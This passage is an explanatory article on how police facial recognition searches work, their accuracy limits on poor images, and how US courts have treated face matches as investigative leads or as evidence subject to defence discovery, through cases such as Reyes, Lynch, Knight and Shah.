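# Facial recognition as an investigative lead and as trial evidence: what the defence can challenge

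## How a face search enters a criminal case, and where courts test evidence

Police use facial recognition software to put a name to an unknown face. An officer submits a picture, and the software compares it with photographs of named people and returns the ones that look most alike. Prosecutors in the United States rarely offer the result at trial, partly because judges have doubted that it is reliable enough for a jury, but police can still use it to decide whom to investigate and arrest. When the result stays out of the trial, judges usually don't examine it in their hearings on forensic methods, so a person can go to jail on a match whose reliability no court has reviewed. This has begun to change. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered basic disclosure about a search in *State v. Miles*, and in November a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in *Osorio v. Kilmer* that an uncorroborated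 match cannot justify an arrest.

Investigative use of facial recognition means running a face search to find or narrow down suspects, without offering the result at trial. Evidentiary use means offering a face match in court as proof of who someone is. Police call the result of an investigative search a lead, meaning that it suggests whom to look into but is not itself treated as proof. A New York trial judge relied on that distinction in *People v. Reyes* in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), written with the Department of Homeland Security and since archived, also relies on it, recommending that police use search results only as a lead and never as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause.

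### From a video still to an arrest

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft from a shop. His lawsuit made the records public, and *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) used them to trace the face search from start to finish.

The Williams search began with surveillance video, which yielded three still images with few pixels on the face. The Michigan State Police analyst noted that the probe image, the picture police submit to the software, was of poor quality but ran the search anyway, which no rule prohibited. Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues, in *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center, Electronic Frontier Foundation*, a 2025 filing supporting the defence in *Miles*, wrote that no police search anywhere had to meet a minimum image quality. The U.S. Department of Justice had recommended a few months earlier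 that agencies set a minimum.

Before the search, an analyst may edit the probe image. The brief's examples come from records that Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law obtained from the New York Police Department. Analysts there pasted another person's open eyes onto a face, used a cloning tool to draw a left cheek and a whole chin, merged photographs of two different people, and used 3D software to fill in the side of a face turned away from the camera. In one case, a poor still gave no useful result, so an analyst who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. Nobody outside the police knows how common such editing is. The software compares whatever face it is given, including any parts an analyst invented.

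The search then runs against a database, also called the gallery. In the Williams case, the gallery held about 49 million images, including photographs from current and expired Michigan driving licences, state identity cards and arrests. The choice of database determines who can appear in the results. For example, a search of arrest photographs can return only people whom police have arrested before.

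The software finds the face in the probe image, aligns it, and uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers, as it has already done for every photograph in the gallery. It then compares the probe's list with each of the others, gives each pair a similarity score, and sorts the gallery by score. The top of that ranking is the candidate list. Michigan's system ran two commercial programs side by side, from Rank One Computing and NEC, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on the Rank One list. His current licence photograph, also in the database, appeared on neither list, and NEC's list did not include him at all.

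An analyst then goes through the candidates and picks the one who looks most like the person in the probe image, or decides that none looks similar enough. In the Williams case, the analyst passed over the eight faces the software had ranked higher, chose the ninth, and reported several features it shared with the probe image. That choice is a human judgment about strangers' faces, which people make badly when the picture is poor.

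The chosen name goes to the detective in a report, usually with a printed warning that the match is only a lead. The detective often puts the candidate's photograph into a photo array, usually six pictures with one suspect and five others, and shows it to a witness. Detroit police did this with Williams, and the person who picked him out had not been present at the theft. The picture in the array may differ from the one the software matched. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Porcha Woodruff, in which the search returned an old booking photograph but police showed the victim an old driving licence photograph, although a newer one existed. The victim chose it. Woodruff had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description had not mentioned a pregnancy, and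 the charges were later dropped.

Sometimes there is no witness, and the detective makes the comparison alone. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, in 2019, police ran a facial recognition search on a photograph from a fake identity card that a shoplifter had left behind. The software returned a picture of Nijeer Parks, the detective judged that the two pictures matched, and Parks spent ten days in jail. As Frascella and colleagues recount, prosecutors took almost a year to drop the charges.

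### Why the list is never empty

Face search software ranks every face in the database by its similarity to the probe image, so every search returns a top-ranked face, even if the person in the image has no photograph in the database. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* and suggest that, when the right person is missing, a face may rank first because of something incidental, such as a similar beard, expression or lighting.

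A threshold, a minimum score below which the system returns nothing, can keep a face search from listing candidates when the right person is not in the database. Police searches often run without one. In *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these programs, says a threshold suits automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where few people are available to correct mistakes. It says ranking without a threshold suits police work after a crime, because a human reviewer will judge the candidates. The reviewer therefore has to notice when the right person is not among them.

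NIST defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people who are not in the database that nonetheless return someone at or above the threshold. Without a threshold, that rate is 100 per cent by construction. For investigative searches, NIST instead reports how often the software fails to rank the right person near the top when that person is in the database. A program can do very well on that measure and still produce a wrong name every time the culprit is not in the database, and an investigator with a still from a video usually cannot know whether the culprit is in it.

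In *Minnesota v. Archambault*, a state trial court excluded a face match in September 2024. Frascella and colleagues quote the court's finding that the system "is designed to produce possibilities". The procedure in that case did not stop an analyst from pursuing candidates whose scores were below 60 per cent of the scale.

The more people a database holds, the more likely it is that one of them closely resembles the person being searched for but is someone else. In the earlier research that Argueta and colleagues review, adding people to a database raised the scores of the highest-scoring wrong candidates and left the scores of correct candidates about the same.

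### What a similarity score measures

In the systems that Bhatta and colleagues tested, the network describes each face with 512 numbers. If *a* and *b* are the descriptions of two faces, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, $s = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a||b|}$, which is largest when the two descriptions point the same way. Commercial programs use their own scales. NIST lists some that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, and from 300 to 10,000, and warns that scores "cannot be understood as probabilities of match".

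*Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), includes an example in which four programs compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 program from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on it. A 2014 program from NEC scored the same pair at 0.562, which was a failed match. Anyone who read the scores as 41 and 56 per cent would wrongly conclude that the NEC program had found the stronger match.

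Even a perfectly calibrated scale would not give the probability that the top candidate is the culprit, because that also depends on how likely the culprit was to be in the database before the search, which the software cannot measure. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched a gallery of 12,926 Black men using probe images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The threshold that worked best in hindsight accepted 63.2 per cent of searches for men who were in the gallery and 37.7 per cent of searches for men who were not. At those rates, if half of all searches are for enrolled men, 63 per cent of accepted searches concern an enrolled man. If only one search in five is for an enrolled man, the figure falls to 30 per cent with the same software and threshold. Even when the man was enrolled, between 16 and 34 per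 cent of accepted searches ranked somebody else's face first, across the galleries tested at that image quality.

Pangelinan and colleagues know of no standard, in research or police practice, for deciding whether the person sought is in the database. The best score threshold for this decision ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, depending mostly on image quality, so the threshold has to change with the image. A score that is strong evidence of a match for one image may mean little for another. The researchers propose dropping scores for this decision and instead checking whether ten separately trained networks all rank the same person first. When all ten agreed, that person was the right man at least 97 per cent of the time, but on the worst images the method missed more than half of the men who were in the database.

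### Accuracy on good images and on poor ones

Current software is very accurate on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in NIST's evaluations at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. With undamaged mugshots, Pangelinan and colleagues could distinguish men who were in the database from men who were not 99.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with later and worse pictures of himself. Programs available in 2026 ranked his portrait first when he searched with a picture taken in full profile.

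He adds that such success requires a recent, leading program, a photograph of the person in the database that is not too old, and an unmanipulated image with limited quality problems. A still from a shop camera can fail several of these requirements at once. The headline accuracy figures come from quite different pictures. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) suggests that confusion between the two kinds of picture, and the resulting mistaken confidence in what surveillance images can support, may have contributed to the documented wrongful arrests.

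Accuracy can fall abruptly as picture quality worsens. When Pangelinan and colleagues reduced their probe images until about six pixels separated the eyes, the best possible threshold still sorted 86 to 94 per cent of searches correctly. At about five pixels the figure was 63 to 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Forensic guidance that Merino and colleagues cite puts the comfortable range at 64 to 128 pixels. Pangelinan and colleagues used artificially degraded mugshots of men from one demographic group, and their gallery was thousands of times smaller than Michigan's. Real stills add odd angles, shadows and hats, usually several together, so the percentages do not transfer to any particular case, but accuracy very probably still falls as the picture gets worse.

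It is less clear whether poor images produce more misses, more false positives or both. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated 50,000 synthetic faces, drew 167 of them to form a database, and searched it with 167 more pictures, about half of which showed people in the database. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time and repeated the exercise 256 times. Misses rose as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. The false positive rate peaked near the original quality, at about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Grother, however, warns that low resolution produces false positives, and shows two different people receiving a high score when the images are tiny.

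Part of the conflict comes from the set-up. Cuellar and colleagues used a fixed cut-off, and blur lowers every score, so fewer faces of any kind get past it. Pangelinan and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which on the worst images rejected every unenrolled man but also about 99 per cent of the enrolled ones. An investigative search without a cut-off has no such protection, because it still returns a top-ranked face when all the scores are low. The reassuring half of the synthetic-face result therefore applies to agencies that enforce a minimum score, as the U.S. Department of Justice recommends, and is little guide to the others. A database of 167 faces is also far too small to contain many lookalikes. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that even on bad images the software beats many traditional forensic methods, but their experiment cannot establish that for a search of 49 million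 photographs.

Error rates also differ between demographic groups. Cuellar and colleagues found higher rates for women and for Black people, and the highest for Black women. In NIST's demonstration table, one program wrongly matched West African women about 19 times as often as it did Eastern European women, and East Asian women about 200 times as often. The second ratio is partly due to the test gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian as Eastern European women and so offered more chances of a false match.

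### Where American law can test police work

At several points in a criminal case, a judge or defence lawyer can examine what police did. A particular event triggers each of these opportunities.

An arrest requires probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. This standard is well below the one for conviction at trial, and the Supreme Court has declined to express it as a percentage. Police apply it first. If they arrest someone without a warrant and keep them in custody, a judge must generally review the grounds for the arrest within 48 hours.

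Police need a warrant for most searches of a home or phone, and to enter a suspect's home to make an arrest. An officer swears to the facts in an affidavit, and a judge decides whether they amount to probable cause, normally without hearing from the suspect. The defence can challenge the affidavit later at a *Franks* hearing if it first makes a substantial showing that the officer lied or was reckless with the truth.

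Discovery begins once prosecutors file charges. Statutes and court rules list what the prosecution must give the defence before trial, often on request. The federal rules include scientific test results and documents that are material to preparing a defence. Some states, including New Jersey, require considerably more.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. *Brady* disclosure applies whether or not the defence asks, and it covers evidence that damages a prosecution witness's credibility and evidence the police knew about but did not tell the prosecutor. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome.

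A suppression hearing follows a defence motion to exclude evidence because of how police obtained it. The usual grounds are an unlawful search or arrest. A defendant can also argue that police ran an identification procedure, such as a photo array, so suggestively that the witness's choice is unreliable.

At an admissibility hearing, the judge examines the method behind scientific or expert evidence that one side wants to put before the jury and the other opposes. Under the older standard, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), the judge asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. New York and Minnesota still use versions of this standard, and Minnesota's, which the *Archambault* court applied, also requires that the particular test be reliable. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) or something close to it, under which the judge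 assesses reliability directly. The judge considers whether the method has been tested, its known error rate, peer review, the standards that control its use, and general acceptance.

Cross-examination comes last. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, so the defence may question prosecution witnesses about mistakes, bias and how police handled the identification. The right covers people whose testimony the prosecution uses. An eyewitness who picked the defendant from a photo array will normally testify, but the analyst who chose the defendant's face from a candidate list will testify only if one side calls him.

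## The case for treating a match as a lead the defence need not examine

Police and prosecutors who defend the present practice say a defendant loses nothing when the analyst does not testify. The search gave detectives a name. They then went looking for evidence, and the jury hears what they found, such as a witness who picked the defendant out, a video, or stolen goods in a cupboard. The defence can attack that evidence, and the jury can acquit if it is weak. On this view, how the detective first came across the name hardly matters if the evidence is strong.

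American law already treats other sources of suspicion this way. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a search warrant that began with an anonymous letter, because detectives had confirmed enough of the letter's details themselves. The state did not have to show that anonymous letters are generally reliable. In *Moore v. Illinois* (1972), the Court found no constitutional duty to give "a complete and detailed accounting to the defense of all police investigatory work".

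The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police (2025) quoted that line in a brief supporting the State in *Miles* and compared the software to a confidential informant. New Jersey lets prosecutors keep an informant's name secret unless the defendant makes a strong showing of need. In *State v. Milligan* (1976), the state's Supreme Court saw little need to name an informant who played "only a marginal role", such as passing on tips. The chiefs would treat most face searches the same way.

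The facts of *Miles* suit the argument well. A search on an Instagram photograph produced a booking photograph of Tybear Miles, and his sister and former girlfriend later recognised him in the surveillance video. Both knew his face well and were probably unaware that police had used facial recognition. If the software had returned the wrong man, detectives would have gone to that man's family, who would presumably not have recognised the person in the video.

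The comparison with tips also limits what police may do. An uncorroborated anonymous tip is not probable cause, and police forces tell their officers the same about a match. Garvie (2023) quotes a warning in capital letters on the Michigan State Police report form that the lead "is not probable cause to arrest", and a similar rule in the New York Police Department's patrol guide. The trial judge in *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio murder case, likened a match to an anonymous informant's word, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The judge in *Osorio v. Kilmer* applied the same limit to an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). People who hold the lead view can therefore condemn the arrest of Nijeer Parks, on the ground that the detective was wrong to stop investigating,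 without changing their minds about discovery.

But a match rests on resemblance alone, whereas a hotline caller usually claims to know something about the crime, and detectives can test that claim. An innocent man named by a spiteful caller probably won't look like the robber, and a witness who sees his photograph will probably say so. An innocent man at the top of a candidate list probably will look like the robber, so a stranger picking out his photograph is weaker confirmation of a match than of a tip. Recognition by a suspect's sister is much less open to this problem.

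The informant's privilege also protects informants from retaliation, a risk that doesn't arise with software. Fewer people would talk to police if courts routinely exposed them. The chiefs rely on another concern, raised in *Milligan*, that defendants would demand the secret in the hope that the State would drop the case to protect it. That could happen with software too, if a vendor refused to hand over its code.

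### The cost of opening up the search

Most police departments license their software from a vendor and have no access to its source code. The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police argues that a department would need the vendor's help to produce the code. The vendor might refuse, insist on supervising the process, or stop selling to police altogether. Small departments may have no one who can handle such a request, and could face penalties for late or inaccurate answers about a product they don't own or understand. The chiefs expect defence lawyers to "weaponize" discovery by sending the same long list of demands to every department in the state.

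In a Bronx case that The Appeal covered, the New York Police Department added that disclosure could endanger future investigations and would violate its software supplier's trade-secret protections. It also saw no reason to examine its investigative steps, since prosecutors did not plan to call the officers or introduce the match. A defence lawyer called the trade-secret argument "absurd".

If the defence could also challenge the match at trial, jurors in a burglary case could spend days on neural networks and error rates to assess a result the prosecution never mentioned. Judges routinely exclude side issues to avoid taking up the jury's time in this way.

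These are good arguments against handing over source code in every case, but poor ones against handing over the probe image and the candidate list. Those disclose very little about how the program works, and a department that has kept them can copy them from its own records. The New Jersey chiefs largely accept this. In their brief, they say a defendant remains free to find out how detectives used the software, including whether it returned other matches. They would even allow access to the code in rare cases, such as where the software produced a "random or uncorroborated lead". The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents police executives from dozens of the largest cities in the United States and Canada, went further in 2021. It recommended that departments disclose the use of facial recognition in discovery, according to Biometric Update's *Disclose facial recognition in discovery,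 no live biometric surveillance*. Some courts have required less disclosure from prosecutors than these police organisations would.

### How the label closes each route

The word "lead" has no special legal force. Treating a match as a lead can keep the defence from examining it because the legal routes for challenging police work usually do not apply to an investigative search.

| Route | What opens it | The prosecutor's answer when the match is only a lead |
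|---|---|---|
| Admissibility hearing | One side offers scientific or expert evidence for trial | We are not offering the match, so there is no method for the judge to test |
| Suppression hearing on an identification | Police arrange for a witness to view a suspect or photographs | The software is not a witness, and the analyst did not see the crime |
| *Brady* disclosure | Undisclosed evidence favours the accused and is material | Other evidence proves guilt, so the verdict would have been the same |
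| Discovery rules | The material is relevant to the charges or the defence | We will not rely on the search, so its flaws are irrelevant |
| Cross-examination | A witness testifies | We are not calling the analyst |

Each answer, on its own, applies an ordinary rule in the usual way. It would be odd, for example, for a judge to hold a hearing on the reliability of evidence that nobody had offered.

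However, the routes depend on one another. A defendant who can't get the candidate list through discovery will struggle to show that it was material under *Brady*. Without an admissibility hearing, no expert testifies about the program's error rates, and the defence has less to support a request for discovery. The prosecutor also decides whether to use the match at trial. A prosecutor who distrusts the software has more reason to leave the match out, and then no judge examines the software. Supporters of the lead view would reply that the system should work this way, because it keeps evidence of doubtful reliability from the jury.

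The defence can get a suppression hearing on a photo array, even when a face search supplied the suspect. At that hearing the judge asks how police showed the photographs to the witness, and the reason the defendant's photograph was included is usually irrelevant.

### *People v. Reyes*

On 29 September 2019, security cameras recorded a burglar entering a mail room on West 113th Street in Manhattan to steal packages. The detective on the case made stills from the video and sent them to the police department's Facial Identification Section. Its software produced a single "possible match", a mugshot of Luis Reyes. The report carried a prominent warning that the match was only a lead and did not create probable cause.

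The detective pulled Reyes's police file, which held the same mugshot and photographs of distinctive tattoos on his forearms. After studying them, he watched the videos again and recognised the burglar as Reyes. He then issued a "probable cause I-card" to other officers. It had three stills from the video showing the tattoos, but not Reyes's name or mugshot. Officers recognised Reyes from the card on 14 October and arrested him.

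Prosecutors notified the defence that the detective had made an "identification", saying they did so only out of caution. Reyes asked the court to bar any use of the software's results, to let him challenge the detective's recognition at a suppression hearing, and to order discovery about the software. Mark Dwyer (2020) refused all three requests in *People v Reyes*.

New York's suppression statute lets a judge review an identification procedure that may have steered the witness. Dwyer explained that in such a procedure police generally show a suspect or photographs to a witness to the crime, who compares them with a memory. The detective in *Reyes* had no memory of the burglary and had watched a recording of it to see whether he knew the man. Dwyer relied on *People v. Gee* (2002), in which a shop clerk watched a tape of her own robbery. New York's highest court held that she had no selection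 to make, because the only person she could confirm as the robber was the man on the tape robbing her. The detective had learned the suspect's face from a file and had not been at the crime, but Dwyer called this "a distinction without a difference".

Dwyer knew of no New York criminal trial in which a court had admitted a facial recognition match as proof of identity, and he found no agreement among experts that matches are reliable enough for that purpose. He classed facial recognition with other techniques that police may use to find suspects even though the results are inadmissible. He acknowledged the fear that officials will use it against protesters, but thought that fear had little to do with a search on a picture of a man committing a burglary. He saw no reason to invent a new suppression doctrine, or to allow discovery about software that police had used as "a simple trigger for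 investigation", except as the state's discovery statute might require.

A court can consistently say that experts don't agree a method is reliable and still decline to examine it, because the *Frye* standard governs what a jury may hear. But the remark means that the ruling depended on the detective's later recognition being sound, and here the comparison with *Gee* is shaky. Nobody in *Reyes* doubted that the man in the video was the burglar; the dispute was over whether he was Reyes. The detective considered that question after receiving a report that named Reyes as a possible match and studying Reyes's photographs. Dwyer wrote that nothing in such a viewing suggests whether the answer should be yes or no, but a report with one name on it surely suggests yes.

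The tattoos make the outcome easier to defend than the reasoning. Face software does not compare forearms, so a distinctive tattoo that appears in both the police file and the video is evidence the search did not select for. Dwyer could have ruled on that narrower ground but didn't, so prosecutors can cite his opinion in cases without tattoo evidence.

He left any mistake by the detective to the jury, and this is the best reply to the complaint that no court tested the match. Jurors can compare the video with the defendant themselves, without trusting the detective, the analyst or the software. That is a real safeguard when the video is clear and the tattoos are visible, but with a blurred still, jurors have to do what the analyst did and compare a bad picture with a stranger whom the software ranked highly because he resembles it. They don't see the faces that ranked second and third. Most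 American convictions also come from guilty pleas, in which no jury makes the comparison.

### *Lynch v. State*

Willie Lynch did have a jury trial. In September 2015, two undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself Midnight. He had approached too suddenly for them to start their recording equipment, so one officer took pictures with his phone. According to the ACLU's *Amici Curiae Brief of American Civil Liberties Union* (2019), the officer took them while holding an old prepaid phone to his ear and pretending to be on a call. The pictures show the seller at an angle and are blurred in places.

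The officers did not know the man, so they sent the photographs to a crime analyst. She looked for people police had arrested at the address of the sale, without success. She then searched for the nickname and found several Midnights, none of whom looked like the man in the picture. Finally she ran one of the photographs through FACES, a facial recognition system that the Pinellas County sheriff operates for police across Florida. Lynch was the first result, with a rating of one star. The analyst did not know how many stars were possible or how the program worked. She sent the officers Lynch's photograph and his entire criminal record, and they concluded that he was Midnight.

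Lynch's only defence was that the police had the wrong man. He asked for the photographs of the other candidates and the other Midnights, but the trial judge refused, ruling that they were not relevant. The jury heard from the officers but not the analyst, and convicted him. The judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

On 27 December 2018, the Florida District Court of Appeals affirmed the conviction in *Lynch v. State*, 260 So. 3d 1166. It held that Lynch had not shown the undisclosed photographs to be material under *Brady*, and gave three reasons. He could not show that the other candidates resembled him, so he could not show that their photographs supported his claim that one of them was the culprit. His lawyer had not wanted to call the analyst, since her testimony would only have backed up the officers. And the jury had compared the officers' photograph with Lynch himself and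 with confirmed photographs of him.

Critics of the decision attack the first reason most often. Criminal Legal News pointed out that neither Lynch nor his appeal lawyer had seen the photographs of the four other candidates, so they could not show whom those men resembled. In a request for a rehearing, his public defender argued that Lynch should get a new trial if any of them looked like him or the seller.

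The State argued in its appeal brief, quoted at length in Conarck's *Police surveillance technology under fire in appeal*, that the other photographs "played no role" because the analyst sent the detectives only one and they relied on nothing else. It added that there was no evidence that the other candidates had made her doubt her choice. But Lynch claimed that one of the other men might have sold the drugs, and a jury could have found that plausible whether or not the officers had seen the man's picture. The State's argument would be a good answer if he had claimed that the officers wavered between several faces.

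*Brady* puts the burden on the defendant, and a court can't order a new trial over every document that might have helped. But judges can easily avoid this problem by looking at the disputed material in private. The trial judge in Lynch's case could have looked at the four photographs in a few minutes, but Lynch's lawyers complained that the judge never held a hearing on whether the photographs favoured him.

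The second reason is stronger. A lawyer who tells the jury that a program listed four other men also has to tell them that it ranked her client first and that an analyst agreed, so some defence lawyers would rather keep the whole search out of evidence. But Lynch's lawyer made that choice without knowing what the other men looked like. She might have decided differently if one of them closely resembled Lynch.

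The third is again the jury's own comparison, this time with pictures much worse than a steady security video. It can show that the jurors thought Lynch looked like Midnight, but not what they would have thought if they had also seen another candidate's face.

The ACLU, joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology and the Innocence Project, asked the Florida Supreme Court to take the case. They argued mainly that the comparison with human sources supports disclosure. If an eyewitness had picked out several people with about the same confidence, or had admitted to being unsure, prosecutors would have had to disclose it, so the groups argued that prosecutors should also disclose the software's other candidates and its one-star rating. They also cited *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial over undisclosed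 evidence even though four eyewitnesses had identified the defendant in court.

A face search differs from an eyewitness who hesitates between two men. The witness is drawing on a memory of the crime, whereas the search almost always returns runners-up, however good the first match is. If every runner-up counted as an alternative suspect, nearly every search would produce *Brady* material. The argument for disclosure is much stronger when the top candidate scored poorly or barely ahead of the next. It is hard to say whether that was so in Lynch's case, because the analyst could not say what scale FACES used for its star ratings. *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* quotes Somil Trivedi of the ACLU joking that anyone who has used Yelp knows what one star means, but Yelp's ratings are known to be out of five. The defence had asked for the candidates' photographs, and it also needed to know what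 the rating meant.

Lynch also challenged the officers' identification of him. Labelling the match a "lead" did not prevent this challenge, because the officers had met the seller and were ordinary eyewitnesses. The State conceded that showing a witness a single photograph is "generally considered highly suggestive". The Florida District Court of Appeals assumed that the procedure had been unnecessarily suggestive but still found the identifications reliable enough, because the officers had been face to face with the seller for much of an encounter lasting a few minutes, had paid attention, and had identified Lynch about eight days later. One officer was certain, and the other had seen Lynch in the area before. The certainty is a weak reason, since the officers had by then received Lynch's photograph from an analyst who believed he was the seller, along with a criminal record that, according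 to Conarck, included drug sales.

As in *Reyes*, the people who used the software did not vouch for it. According to the ACLU, a prosecutor acknowledged on the record that FACES was probably not reliable enough for trial. *Court Ruling Denying Criminal Defendant Access to Nonmatches* (2019) reported that the Florida Supreme Court decided in July 2019 that it lacked jurisdiction. The court therefore never considered the merits, and the lower court's decision stood.

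### Candidate lists and discovery in New York

In September 2020, a month before *Reyes*, a Brooklyn judge held in *The People of the State of New York v. Casey Knight* (Hecht, 2020) that the complete candidate list was neither discoverable nor *Brady* material. Knight was charged with burglary. A detective had compared stills from surveillance video with a police database, and the software returned 243 candidates, as it did on every search. Photographs of Knight ranked first, second, third, fifth, sixth and seventh. The detective looked at only the first 13 candidates. Prosecutors gave the defence those 13 pictures, and Knight asked for the other 230.

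Hecht compared those 230 to the photographs in a mug book, the album of arrest pictures that police show to witnesses. Some of the photographs may look like the defendant, but the resemblance isn't evidence that someone else committed the crime. No witness had seen any of the 230, and the detective had not compared them with the video. Hecht noted that the software did not consider race, gender, or whether a person was in prison or dead when the burglaries happened, so it may have returned people who could not have been the burglar. The lead had also turned out not to matter, because police identified and arrested Knight by other means.

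The ruling is hard to fault on these facts, but it is narrower than it first appears, because Knight received every candidate that a person had examined. Lynch, by contrast, received none of the other candidates, although the analyst had reviewed them. Oddly, the court relied on the software's ranking to deny Knight disclosure, even though the prosecution had promised not to rely on the software. Hecht reasoned that the lower-ranked pictures could not help Knight because the software had given him "unchallenged pride of place".

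Johnson (2025), in *The People of the State of New York v. Muhammad Shah*, went further in treating a match as a lead. A sixteen-year-old girl said a man had groped her on a New York bus. About three weeks later she believed she saw him again, and her parents went to the police. Officers found bus video of a man staring at her and put his picture on a flyer. The police department's own face search failed. The Department of Homeland Security then ran the flyer through its system and reported a match to Muhammad Shah. Police put his driving licence photograph into a photo array, and the girl picked him.

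Shah's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the source code, the probe image, the match's rank and score, and confirmation that the police department's search had found nobody. Johnson refused them all, partly because the federal agency held the records and New York's discovery law does not bind it. Johnson also considered the software "merely an investigatory tool" whose flaws had no bearing on the charges, unlike a breath-testing machine in a drunk-driving case, whose reading proves an element of the crime. Even if the software was prone to false positives, the girl had described her attacker before the search and identified Shah after it. Johnson therefore found the software's reliability immaterial unless the defence could show that police had run the photo array illegally.

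The breath-test contrast is the clearest statement of the lead view in any of these rulings, and it correctly describes what each machine proves at trial. Johnson's account of the other evidence is less careful. Johnson wrote that, before the match, the girl had described "the defendant" and police had seen "the defendant" on the video. At that stage they had a description and a video of an unknown man. The match, and then the array, connected that man with Shah. The array was the only evidence in the opinion, apart from the match, that connected them, and it included Shah's photograph because of the software.

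These New York decisions come from trial-level judges and do not bind other courts. Another judge in the state was stricter, dismissing a case in which investigators had used facial recognition without authorisation and prosecutors had not validly certified their discovery, as Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* recounts. Outside New York, the lead view lost support in 2026. New Jersey's Supreme Court held unanimously in *Miles* that disclosure is required even when prosecutors will not offer the match as evidence, as Knapp (2026) reported. In July, Biometric Update reported that a judge in Washington, D.C., had told prosecutors to provide more information about a search with Clearview AI's software.

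New York's legislature has changed the statute that Dwyer left as an exception. Prosecutors there used to owe the defence everything that related to "the subject matter of the case". *The People of the State of New York v. Jarnel Cameron*, which did not involve facial recognition, explains that since August 2025 they have owed a fixed list of items plus anything else relevant to the subject matter of the charges "or a defense thereto". The court read the change as narrowing what prosecutors must disclose, which should help those who call the search a mere lead. But the words "or a defense thereto" may help defendants who claim mistaken identity, because they can argue that the record of how police arrived at their names is relevant to that defence.

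## The case for treating the search as part of the identification

Defence lawyers and civil liberties groups regard a face search as an identification, because someone compared a picture of the culprit with pictures of other people and decided which of them was the culprit. Several of the groups argued in *Lynch* that prosecutors should therefore disclose signs that a match was doubtful, just as they would disclose a bystander's doubts about an identification. Trivedi (2019), in *Florida Is Using Facial Recognition to Convict People*, gives the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s position that defendants have a constitutional right to examine the system's accuracy before being convicted based on its results.

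Clare Garvie's 2023 guide for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) compares a facial recognition search to an eyewitness identification. The software selects faces from a database much as a witness picks one from a photo array, and the analyst then chooses from that selection. Most police forces require no training for this, so the analyst relies on the same natural ability to recognise faces as any witness. A lawyer would therefore want to know similar things about both. The quality of the probe image corresponds to how well the witness saw the culprit, and the rest of the candidate list corresponds to the other people she considered. Some systems show the analyst each candidate's arrest history, which is like telling a witness about a suspect's record before she chooses. Garvie adds that a court could instead compare the analyst to a fingerprint examiner, and that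 the defence should get the same records either way.

Similarity scores are not probabilities, so the handbook chapter Garvie quotes is wrong to equate a 75 per cent match with a witness who is 75 per cent sure. Comparing the analyst to an eyewitness is better, because the analyst did judge a face. But lawyers question an eyewitness about her doubts because the jury is being asked to believe her, which is not true of the analyst. The analyst's doubts matter at trial only if they affect something the jurors hear.

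The groups that want the search treated as part of the identification argue that the witness who testifies saw the defendant's photograph only because the search produced it. In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), Rouse uses the term "witness-washing" for the practice in which police run the search, a witness picks the result from an array, and prosecutors disclose only the witness's choice. Rouse counted three appellate decisions on police face searches in the 24 years since police first adopted the technology, and none evaluated its reliability. In one of them, *Geiger v. State* (2017), a Maryland court wrote that "[r]eliability does not matter" because the computer's identification was not evidence in court.

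New Jersey's public defenders also use the police chiefs' comparison with informants, but to argue for disclosure. Sellitti and Lerer (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae*, filed in *Miles*, ask the court to imagine that an informant rather than a program had supplied the defendant's name. They say the State would have to disclose why it thought the informant reliable, whether he had a grudge, and what police had promised him. The chiefs rely on the State's power to keep an informant's name secret. Both could be right about informants, since a court can protect an informant's name and still order disclosure of his track record, which a program also has.

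### *State v. Arteaga*

The Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court was the first appellate court to accept the defence view, in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023).

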